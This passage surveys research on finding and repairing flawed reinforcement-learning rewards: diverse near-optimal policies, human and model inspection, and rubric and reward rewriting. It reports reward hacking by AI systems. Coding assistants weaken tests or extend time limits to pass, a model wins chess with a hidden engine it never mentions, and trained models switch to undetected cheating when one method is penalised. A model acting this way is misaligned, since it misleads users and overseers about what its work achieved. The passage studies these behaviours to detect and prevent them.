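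Brindise and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid with holes in the ice, where the agent slips sideways on 10% of its moves. They found one corridor when they required 99% of the best return, and a second when they lowered the requirement to 90%. The agent followed the second corridor to its end in 72.6% of attempts, compared with 48.6% for the first, so someone worried about the holes might prefer the second despite its lower return.

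This approach can also provide evidence that a route is not worth considering, which a hundred identical runs with new seeds would not do. If training in a corridor works properly but still falls short, the program can skip every longer corridor that starts the same way. However, the number of corridors can grow up to fourfold with each added cell, and Brindise and colleagues leave the choice of useful corridors to the user. Corridors also have no obvious equivalent for a robot's gait or a piece of code.

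### How much more do these searches find?

The table compares new seeds with a deliberate search for variety on the same tasks.

| Task | What the researchers counted | New seeds | Search for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey (RAID) | Shot types and positions | 2 in 20 runs | 10 in 10 rounds |
| StarCraft, two maps (RSPO) | Visibly different policies out of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Football, three attackers (SIPO) | Passing routes in 4 policies | 2.7 | 3.0 |
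| Football, counter-attack (SIPO) | Passing routes in 4 policies | 1.7 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Football, corner kick (SIPO) | Passing routes in 4 policies | 2.0 | 2.7 to 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah (RePPO) | Effective number of behaviours in 32 policies | 1.04 | 6.02 |
| Walking humanoid (RePPO) | Effective number of behaviours in 32 policies | 1.28 | 6.38 |

The largest gains are partly a result of how the researchers counted. RAID's strategies had to differ in shot type or position, and the researchers then counted differences in those same features. RePPO's training and evaluation both used foot contact. The football results are a fairer test because SIPO did not train on passing routes, and the gains there are smaller. The six matching hockey exploits are also convincing because human testers had found them independently.

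A sensible first step is to train with a handful of random seeds. This shows how much results vary by chance, and in a simple task it may reveal most of the behaviours a small search would find. If the trained policies all behave alike, the designer should search deliberately for other behaviours before concluding that the reward permits only one.

### Choosing what counts as different

A deliberate search needs a measure of difference, and the choice of measure affects which differences the designer sees. In RePPO's language model experiment, for example, Hedayatian and colleagues trained sets of five models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and described each solution by four features: its use of Python code, explicit checking, mathematical symbols and formatting. RePPO produced models with clearly different styles, while lowering accuracy by about one percentage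 point. One model added code to its solutions, while others wrote plain prose. The differences were mostly in presentation, as the researchers acknowledge, because most of the features they chose measured presentation. These features would not have distinguished a model that reached right answers by a faulty method.

The independently trained models in the same experiment also differed more than their Vendi Score suggested. With one base model, the score was 1.04, which suggests that the five models were nearly identical. But a simple classifier that read only the text of a solution could identify which model had written it 41% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the new seeds had changed something that the four features barely captured.

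Fuchs and colleagues argue for choosing the measure by hand because a game tester can understand "the same shot within 2 metres" and widen it to 4 metres without knowing any reinforcement learning. Testers can also add known strategies to the list before training starts, so the search does not waste time on intended ways of scoring or on known exploits that the studio cannot yet fix.

A designer who knows which features to measure may still not have been able to put them in the reward from the start, because naming a broad feature is much easier than writing a penalty. For example, a designer can decide to record which surfaces a delivery robot crosses without having thought of flower beds.

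A rough measure can also bring out differences that it doesn't record. RAID recorded only the final shot, but its agents also skated along different paths. Two of them shot from almost the same place but approached it from opposite sides, because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. A tester watching both would see two ways of beating the goalie.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) argue in *AutoQD* for learning the measure instead. Choosing features by hand takes expert knowledge, which is harder to supply as tasks become more complex, and it limits the search to variations somebody has already imagined. A hand-chosen list can leave out the hockey goals scored without a shot, for example.

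AutoQD describes each policy with a long list of numbers, computed from the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. It passes each pair of state and action through many randomly chosen wave functions and averages the results over the policy's trajectories, giving later steps less weight. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, with enough trajectories and functions, the distance between two policies' lists closely approximates a standard distance between the policies' occupancy measures.

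The search method needs a much shorter description, so AutoQD keeps only the few combinations of numbers that vary most among the policies found so far, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. It then searches for new policies that differ in those combinations, updates the description and repeats. Favouring successful policies suits reward repair, since differences among failures are little help in finding what the reward permits.

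But the features that vary most may not be the ones that matter, and a short summary could easily leave out a few steps on a flower bed. The result also depends on how far apart two states must be before the program treats them as different. Whether the measure is learned or chosen by hand, it cannot use information that the program never records or show how policies would differ in situations outside training.

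Learned and hand-chosen measures may lead to similar results in some tasks. DOMiNO measured variety in its standing task with both the original joint readings and features learned by the agent's own network. Policies trained for variety in the joint readings scored 1.21 on that measure and 2.14 on the learned one. Those trained on the learned features scored 1.01 and 2.35. Each set did best on its own measure, but not by much. This is reassuring for bodies whose joint readings already describe their posture well, but it is weaker evidence for tasks where nobody knows what to record.

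A designer who can run two searches should probably use a hand-chosen measure for one and a learned measure for the other. If both searches find the same few behaviours, that is better evidence of a narrow range than more runs with either measure alone.

### How much return to give up

The return margin can be as misleading as the measure. In one of the RePPO experiments, a four-legged body called Ant earned a bonus for every step it survived. Some policies stood still with different combinations of feet on the ground, which made them look very diverse, and they collected enough of the bonus to exceed 10% of the best return. To exclude these policies, Hedayatian and colleagues raised the threshold for Ant to 25%, compared with the 10% they used for other tasks.

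These policies do reveal a weakness in the reward function, which rewards a body for standing still. The designer may not need to fix it if an acceptable gait receives several times as much reward, because successful training will then not end with the body standing still. The weakness matters if training often gets stuck at standing still, or if a later change to the reward function reduces walking's advantage.

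Greater variety often comes with lower returns. On HalfCheetah, RePPO's best policy earned 9,536, close to the 10,185 of the best independent policy. But its retained policies averaged only 4,419, compared with 9,125 for the independent ones. Most of the extra behaviours must have fallen well short of the best return, and a floor of 90% would have removed many of them. The gap was much smaller for the humanoid, where the averages were 6,130 for RePPO and 6,744 for the independent policies. The Vendi Score was about 6 in both tasks, so it does not show this difference.

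A tight floor also has drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues point out that different stable strategies in multiplayer games can earn very different rewards, and Fu and colleagues deliberately accept policies below the optimum for a similar reason. In Monster-Hunt, a tight floor set by the best strategy might exclude apple-eating, even though ordinary training ends up there. A designer who wants to know what the next training run will do should consider such a policy even if it falls outside the near-optimal set.

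When repairing a reward, the designer doesn't have to choose a single margin in advance. They can start the search with a low floor on return, then review the policies from highest return to lowest. As with the delivery robot, the review has to reach at least the first acceptable policy. Below that point, the designer only needs to review policies that ordinary training often produces.

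## Can people or models recognise a wrong success?

Finding several successful policies helps only if a person or model can tell which of them do the task wrongly. Someone watching the delivery robot has to object when it goes through the flower bed but ignore which side of the pavement it uses. Experiments suggest that both people and language models often get such judgments wrong, and that their accuracy depends heavily on what they see.

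### Why experts write rewards that fail

The most detailed evidence about designers comes from the grid study by Booth and colleagues. In its environment, Hungry Thirsty, an agent has to stay fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and walls block some moves. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

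A reward of 1 for each step when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise would express this task exactly. But designers often add hints to speed up learning, and here they can do so by choosing a separate reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Of the 30 experts in the study, 97% added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

Before involving people, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards of this form by computer. They trained ten agents on each reward, counted the fed steps during training and ranked the rewards. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The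 four comparisons gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward that did well under one setting was hardly more likely than any other to do well under the other setting.

One of these rewards gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents averaged between 43 and 51 fed steps per episode, but with 0.99 they averaged between 2 and 10. Switching between four algorithms also greatly changed the rankings of a smaller set of 107 rewards. These counts cover all of training, so they favour rewards that agents learn from quickly, and two rewards with different counts might still lead to the same final policy. Even so, a designer who sees a bad policy can't assume that the reward caused it, since the same reward might have produced a good policy with a different discount factor or algorithm.

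The experts, most of them research students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the task as the best policy for the plain reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% did not encode the task, even though the grid had at most 36 squares.

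One such reward gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.5 per step. If it goes to eat instead, it can expect about nine steps at the higher reward before it gets thirsty, a gain of roughly 4.5, but it then has to walk back hungry and thirsty. If the food is three steps away, the agent loses about 1.7 on the walk back, so the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, it loses about 5, and 61% of the time it gets thirsty before it even reaches the food, so the optimal policy is to stay at the water. The participant who wrote this reward had described the same danger aloud during the session.

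Anyone who inspected this agent only in the easy layout would have found nothing wrong with it. Booth and colleagues see such cases as support for inverse reward design.

The study also found that experts *overfitted* their rewards, choosing ones that suited a particular algorithm or its settings. This analysis covered 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried and abandoned a reward that averaged at least four more fed steps per episode than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one expert's abandoned reward produced about 28 fed steps per episode, while the reward chosen instead produced 0.2. The test did not use the experts' own algorithms and settings, with which their final rewards may have worked well.

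Much of the difficulty came from how the experts thought about reward. Most of them (83%) chose numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst, as if the reward only rated the current step. But a training algorithm adds up the rewards from all the steps, so a mediocre condition that the agent can maintain indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned anything about how rewards add up over time. This habit seems common, because earlier research found that non-experts also judge single steps when they train an agent with feedback.

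Of the practitioners surveyed, 92% usually design rewards by trial and error, which gives them a chance to discover mistakes. But only half of the 30 experts ever pointed to a specific error before changing their reward. The rest apparently changed it without first working out what was wrong.

### Checking a reward against ranked behaviour

If designers have trouble adding up rewards in their heads, a program can do it for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used to score EARS. A person first ranks a set of trajectories, or compares some pairs of them. The program calculates each trajectory's return under a proposed reward and applies Kendall's tau-b to the two orderings:

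coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's judgment and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgment.

For example, suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six pairs formed by these four options, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The calculation requires neither training nor a true reward.

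In a test, 11 practitioners each chose between two Hungry Thirsty rewards 12 times. In every round, they could watch videos of 12 trajectories in order of quality. In four rounds they also saw each reward's coefficient, and in another four they saw the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time with only the rewards and videos, 93% with the coefficient added, and 95% with both the coefficient and the plot.

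The differences that participants had missed were large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two fed steps per episode, compared with 30 to 52 for agents trained on the better one. Without the coefficient, 55% of participants still chose no better than chance. They could not predict the worse policy from four numbers, although they would immediately recognise it on a screen.

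The coefficient also seems to help people who write a reward themselves. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 11 other practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient still had to adjust their weights 44 times on average.

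The coefficient can only reveal flaws that affect the ranked trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot's designer ranks the pavement route first, the 27-step detour second and a robot that never arrives last. The original reward agrees on all three pairs and scores 1. If the designer adds the flower-bed route and ranks it just below the detour, the reward gets two of the six pairs wrong and its coefficient falls to 0.33. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking trajectories that show qualitatively different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated at 0.83 with scores from 1,200. But their trajectories came from partly trained agents, which are unlikely to have discovered every exploit. The near-optimal set would be a good source of more trajectories, because the reward overrates any unacceptable policy in it.

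### How well people judge what they watch

To rank behaviour, people need to understand what they are watching. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do this with the game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four agents on different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as soon as possible. A hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing.

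The best explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, which led people to the right answer 53% of the time. Three others, which described the next action, highlighted parts of the screen or forecast future rewards, scored between 22.5% and 34.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Even with the video, people recognised the agent that was trying to die only 45% of the time. They thought it was pursuing pills and ghosts 28% of the time and trying to survive 21% of the time.

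Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who saw a description of the next action and felt very confident were right only 21% of the time. The participants were members of the public answering quickly about agents that sometimes played badly, so an engineer with more time would probably do better. But the study gives little reason to trust a quick look at one policy. *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes a similar error among people watching a robot learn, who tended to equate visible success with learning.

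How well people judge a policy can depend as much on what they see as on how carefully they look. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if a change has improved a policy. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and knew how many points each ball, each step and the lava were worth. In each of five rounds, they corrected some of the agent's actions, and a program switched the agent to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants then decided whether to keep the new policy.

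One group compared the old and new policies on the board where they had given their corrections. Another group compared the policies on the board where their scores differed most. When the new policy was worse across a range of boards, the first group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second. The first group therefore accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

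The familiar board helped people judge whether a change had improved behaviour on that board, and they felt it showed the effect of their corrections more clearly. But both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations overall, so a designer can't use satisfaction to tell which kind is more informative.

The result is encouraging for reward repair but may be hard to reproduce. The program found the revealing board by using the true reward, which a designer with a faulty reward does not have. A practical version could look for boards where the policies take different actions or reach different states, but some of these differences would be harmless. The participants also had a complete scoring rule to judge by, whereas the designer of the delivery robot had not thought about flower beds and would have to notice the damage and decide that it mattered.

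### One successful policy or several?

These studies suggest that comparisons help, but none tests the central claim for inspection, which is that designers find more flaws in a reward when they see several successful policies for it than when they see only one. There appears to be no controlled experiment comparing the two conditions. Ratner and colleagues found that people write better rewards when they work on one environment at a time, but their study varied the environments and not the policies.

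The closest evidence comes from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which experts gave preferences using one tool that showed pairs of behaviours and another that let them explore and compare groups. Given the same amount of time, the group tool produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. The average true reward was 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with the pairwise tool, but the experts rated the pairwise tool as easier to use. The study supports showing people more behaviours at once, but the behaviours did not all have to score well on a written reward, and the experts did not have to explain what was wrong with them.

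A proper test would give both groups the same viewing time, since people who watch five policies might find more flaws just by watching for longer. It should also include harmless differences, because a designer who objects to everything unfamiliar would catch every flaw but also add many unnecessary penalties.

### Language models as inspectors

Language models could review far more behaviour than people can, if their judgments were reliable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a dataset called TRACE to test their reliability. It contains 517 trajectories, each a conversation of about 26 messages in which an assistant works on a user's code. The assistant hacks the reward in 268 of them, for example by weakening a test or extending a time limit so that slow code passes, and works honestly in the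 other 249. A language model wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

The detection score is a *macro F1*, the average of one F1 score for hacked trajectories and one for honest trajectories. The F1 for hacked trajectories combines the share of flagged trajectories that are real hacks with the share of real hacks that the model flags, and it is low if either share is low. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups.

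Labelling the trajectories by coin toss would score about 50%, so the results for single trajectories are very poor. Some of the models probably labelled too few trajectories as hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never mislabelled a clean trajectory as a hack when given single trajectories, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it was given ten trajectories together. These were leading models in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

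Deshpande and colleagues also measured how group size affected the models' ability to identify the type of hack. Scores rose by about 35% when the group grew from one trajectory to five, but much less from five to ten. A larger group offers more comparisons but also gives the model much more text to process.

Every model also did better as the share of honest examples rose from 25% to 90%. Honest trajectories show what normal work looks like, so a hack stands out among them, whereas in a group of mostly hacks the cheating may look normal. This could be a serious problem for inspecting a near-optimal set. In the boat race, a tight margin might leave only variations on the lagoon loop, with no ordinary race for a model to compare them with. Adding a few runs by human players might help, even if their scores are too low for the set.

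The benefit of groups is less certain than it appears from the scores. The published prompt contains instructions to compare several trajectories and look for outliers, and if the researchers also used it for single trajectories, it may have lowered the single-trajectory scores. Each trajectory also had its own scenario, so the groups did not contain several solutions to one problem. A designer inspecting successful policies would have several solutions to the same problem, and the contrast between them might be more informative.

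The models were much better at recognising changes to tests than hacks they could recognise only by understanding the purpose of the work, such as padding code to make it look more sophisticated. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the result or the assistant had been open about its shortcut. A user may accept bad work without noticing the problem, so acceptance is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

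Other tests of model inspectors gave widely different results. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model 40 trajectories with their task descriptions and outcomes, but no record of how each run had earned its reward. The model was right only 36% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs as hacks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) used a different collection of coding tasks and found that a model gave a hacked run a higher suspicion score than an honest one about 95% of the time. A small detector trained on that collection did equally well at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost.

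An accuracy figure from one setting may therefore not hold in another, including when models review differing software patches. A team could test its own inspector on runs that people have already labelled and give it the verifier's code and records as well as the agent's actions.

### When the intention is unclear

Sometimes an inspector can see exactly what an agent did and still not know whether it was wrong, because the designer never decided whether to allow it. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an example from a small chess experiment that repeated another researcher's test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", then played against a strong chess program. Only a win scored. In 20 games with this wording, the model used a chess engine every time, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its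 final answer.

Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a definition of that ability as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid engines. In five games with this wording, the model never used the engine and lost every time. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

A win still earned 1 point and a loss 0, so with the clearer wording the model gave up points it could have earned. This suggests that under the original wording it may have counted the engine as part of its ability, which is plausible for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools. The model did not mention the engine, which makes this interpretation less convincing, although the instructions did not ask it to explain how it had played.

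The experiment doesn't show that careful wording reliably fixes the problem. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt and tested the five most promising further. One of those five, with a definition that read only "Your own knowledge", still led to engine use in three games out of ten. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that people who use AI for practical work need to know beforehand that it will do what they intend, and can't try every phrasing to find one that works.

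The disputed wins are still useful to a designer because they show that the original wording left the purpose of the task unclear. The verifier should give a win with an engine no points if the purpose is to measure the model's own reasoning, but the same win is a legitimate success if the purpose is to see whether the model can beat a strong opponent by any available means. The designer has to choose between these purposes before repairing anything, and a person comparing the two kinds of game for someone else should be able to answer "it depends" instead of having to choose one.

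## Do rewards rewritten from compared behaviours train better policies?

A designer can compare several behaviours, decide which are wrong and rewrite the reward, but the new reward may not train a better policy. Its new terms might be too narrow, or the policy might learn to get around them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Chasing the Tail*, using language models that answer open-ended questions.

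They compute the reward from a *rubric*, a weighted list of written criteria for one prompt. A verifier, which here is another language model, checks an answer against each criterion:

reward = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. For a question about a patient's symptoms, naming the right diagnosis might have a high weight and mentioning the usual treatment a low one.

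### Why errors at the top of the scale matter most

Before rewriting any rubrics, Zhang and colleagues worked out which errors in a reward do the most damage. Training a language model usually means maximising the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

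With β at 0.1, training multiplies the ratio between the probability of an answer that scores 1 and that of an answer that scores 0.5 by about 148. The trained model therefore rarely gives low-scoring answers, so how the reward ranks them matters little.

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* makes this exact. It places the starting model's answers on a scale of true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and supposes that the reward uses the same scale but may put the answers in the wrong order. After training, the average true quality is

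∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, for u from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the reward scores at u. The model moves equally far from its starting point whatever the order.

With β at 0.1, 63% of the trained model's answers come from the top tenth of scores. A reward that ranks answers correctly raises their average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. If the reward reverses the order of the worse half, the average is still 0.898, but if it reverses the better half, the average drops to 0.60.

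For a single prompt, these top answers are the near-optimal set, so the theorem is a good reason to look for mismatches among them. But the theorem assumes that the reward distinguishes between all the answers, and a rubric often doesn't, because two very good answers may both meet every criterion.

### Adding what distinguishes the top two answers

Zhang and colleagues use such ties to improve the rubric:

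1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The program scores a pool of candidate answers with the current rubric and takes the top two.
3. A language model identifies what distinguishes the two answers and adds it to the rubric, or sharpens an existing criterion.
4. The program returns to step 2 for another round.

In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score, but only one said that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric therefore required answers to say this.

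To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on rubrics from five versions of the procedure. A "good" pair of answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a "great" pair from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" version used a pool of 16 answers per prompt from a wider range of strong models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last column of the table shows how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two strong answers was better, counting ties as errors.

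| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | General win rate | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 39.7% | 47.9% |

Comparing answers helped, but most of the gain came from their quality and number. In health, one good pair added 0.7 percentage points to the win rate. Replacing it with a great pair added 4.1 points, using four great pairs added another 4.9, and making those four pairs diverse added 3.0. Diversity added 1.0 point on the general prompts and 0.7 in finance. It also slightly reduced agreement on strong answers.

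Even the 3-point gain in health is weak evidence that diversity helps. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, without accounting for differences between training runs. The diverse pool also drew on more models, so its top two answers may have been better as well as more varied.

Some of the improvement probably came just from having a stronger model's answers. The model won 25.8% of the health comparisons when trained only to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. That is more than with the initial rubric and almost as many as with one great pair, but far fewer than with four.

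Rubrics rewritten over several rounds of comparison also held up better under long training. With the initial rubric or one rewritten from a single pair, performance peaked early and then fell quickly as the model learned to exploit the rubric. With several rounds, performance still declined, but much later.

The compared answers came from Gemini, which had not been trained on the rubric, so they are unlikely to contain the exploits that a policy learns through such training. The experiment therefore supports rewriting a reward from differences between high-scoring behaviours, but it doesn't test whether differences between trained policies are equally useful.

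GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences between the writer's and judge's preferences would not affect the comparison. But the policies may have learned to match GPT-4.1's preferences rather than to answer well. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provide a partial check. They rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with diverse pairs.

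In a later experiment, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the top-two method as a baseline, with a Gemini model writing the rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, judging the policies. Across three trained models and five measures, the top-two rubrics did better than rubrics written directly from the prompt in all 15 cases, though often by less than a point. Some of the benefit was due to longer answers. For one model, the method raised the win rate on a general benchmark by 7.1 points, but by only 1.7 after a correction for length.

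*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method closer to inspecting trained policies. It compares pairs of responses during training and turns the differences into new criteria, which can cover errors that appear only as the policy changes. On three benchmarks covering general requests and expert-level science questions, policies trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher than those trained with human-written rubrics alone. This also supports rewriting rewards from comparisons, although the maximum gain doesn't show how large the typical gain was.

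### Automated reward writing for robots

In robotics, language models usually write the reward as a program. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) developed the loop described earlier, in which a language model revises the best reward from each round using a record of how that reward's parts changed during training. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round, and a given measure of success determined which was best. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

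The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Revision contributed to this, since two rounds of 16 rewards gave better results than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 was given only the success measure, without a record of the reward's parts, the average score fell by 28.6%.

However, Eureka starts with a measure of success that the researchers treat as correct. Its search finds rewards that are easier to learn from, but it can't detect anything the measure omits. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the automatic record with written comments from a person watching a simulated humanoid run. The person asked for a safer and more stable gait, which the measure did not capture. The new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the one from the ordinary search.

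*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of observation. It gives the example of a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but might earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs while dragging the back ones. A person watching a video would notice this at once, but the training statistics might not show it.

ROOT keeps a tree of experiments. Each branch records a reward, the policy trained on it and what happened when that policy ran. At each step, language models discuss the earlier experiments, choose a reward to revisit and propose a change. ROOT trains a new policy from scratch on the revised reward, and a video model describes how the policy's behaviour differs from the request. Failed attempts stay in the tree, so the search can go back to a partial success after a bad revision.

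On seven simulated tasks, a panel of other video models rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People compared the policies on three of the tasks and preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of comparisons, so the preference was negligible on at least one task.

ROOT also didn't lead on every measurement. In simulation, its crab-like crawl matched the intended pattern of which feet touch the ground together 48% of the time, compared with 65% for an earlier method. The video ratings have problems too, because the panel gave 3.94 to a trotting policy that scored 0% on the corresponding simulator measure.

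Without its record of earlier experiments, ROOT's average rating on three tasks fell from 3.98 to 2.80, and its score from simulator measurements fell from 51% to 11%. Removing the video feedback as well reduced them to 1.84 and 2%. This suggests that comparing attempts helps language models revise rewards. But the reported uncertainty covers only repeated runs of one selected policy, and another search could end with a quite different reward.

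In both Eureka and ROOT, the policies being compared come from different rewards. Suppose the delivery robot trains once with a flower penalty and once without. It crosses the flower bed without the penalty and goes through the bedroom with it. This comparison shows the effect of the penalty, provided that the seed did not cause the difference. But before training again, the designer also needs to know that the bedroom and pavement routes earn almost the same return under the new reward, which the comparison doesn't show. ROOT could show this by training several varied policies on each promising reward and giving them all to the video model, but each extra policy would require more compute.

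### What a rewritten rubric can still leave out

A rubric can improve without covering everything that makes an answer good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and looked for cases where the verifier wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion, and cases where an answer met the criteria but was still bad.

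To detect verifier errors, three leading models checked the same criteria. The measure was the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Typical errors included crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion and assuming that an answer had made a point it never stated.

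The other problem remained in the medical run with the stronger verifier. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared whole answers without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

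A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specified content. Criteria that do this carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the proportion of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the proportion of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell slightly. A rubric writer can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement that a model might add. However, the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

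Comparing two excellent answers may make the imbalance worse, because the obvious difference is often something that only one of them includes. In *Chasing the Tail*, comparisons of good answers led to new penalties and prohibitions somewhat more often than comparisons of great answers, and accounted for two thirds of the revisions that corrected plain errors. Someone repairing a rubric should therefore probably compare high-scoring answers, including some that are bad.

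Results from Mahmoud and colleagues also make HealthBench scores a weaker check on the top-two method. In their medical run with the stronger verifier, the HealthBench score rose until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. About 76% of HealthBench's weight rewards the presence of content, so a rising score may partly reflect longer and fuller answers. The win rates in *Chasing the Tail* are better evidence on this point, because GPT-4.1 compared whole answers.

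### How a repair can favour flaws nobody has found

Penalising a known flaw can make an unknown one more common. If two bad behaviours both earn more reward than the intended behaviour and the designer penalises only one, training may shift the policy towards the other. For example, the delivery robot began going through the bedroom in response to the flower penalty.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to answer simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. For questions about colour, the flawed reward adds 0.1 for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A detector recognises the first three words but not "indeed". When the researchers used the detector to subtract reward, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

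A larger model did something similar on arithmetic puzzles. It could cheat in three ways, and the detector recognised only one. The model used the detectable method in most attempts when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty eliminated that method, but the model cheated in another way about 26% of the time, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A designer who relied on the detector would have seen no cheating and might have concluded that the repair had worked.

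This objection applies to inspection as well as to automatic detectors, since people who look at five policies may miss a sixth that is worse. It also applies to Preference-Based Reward Repair, which lowers the reward only for behaviour that a person has seen and rejected. But a penalty can redirect training towards an unpenalised flaw only if that flaw still earns more than acceptable behaviour and training can find it. The route through the greenhouse, for example, earns less than the pavement, so it isn't a danger.

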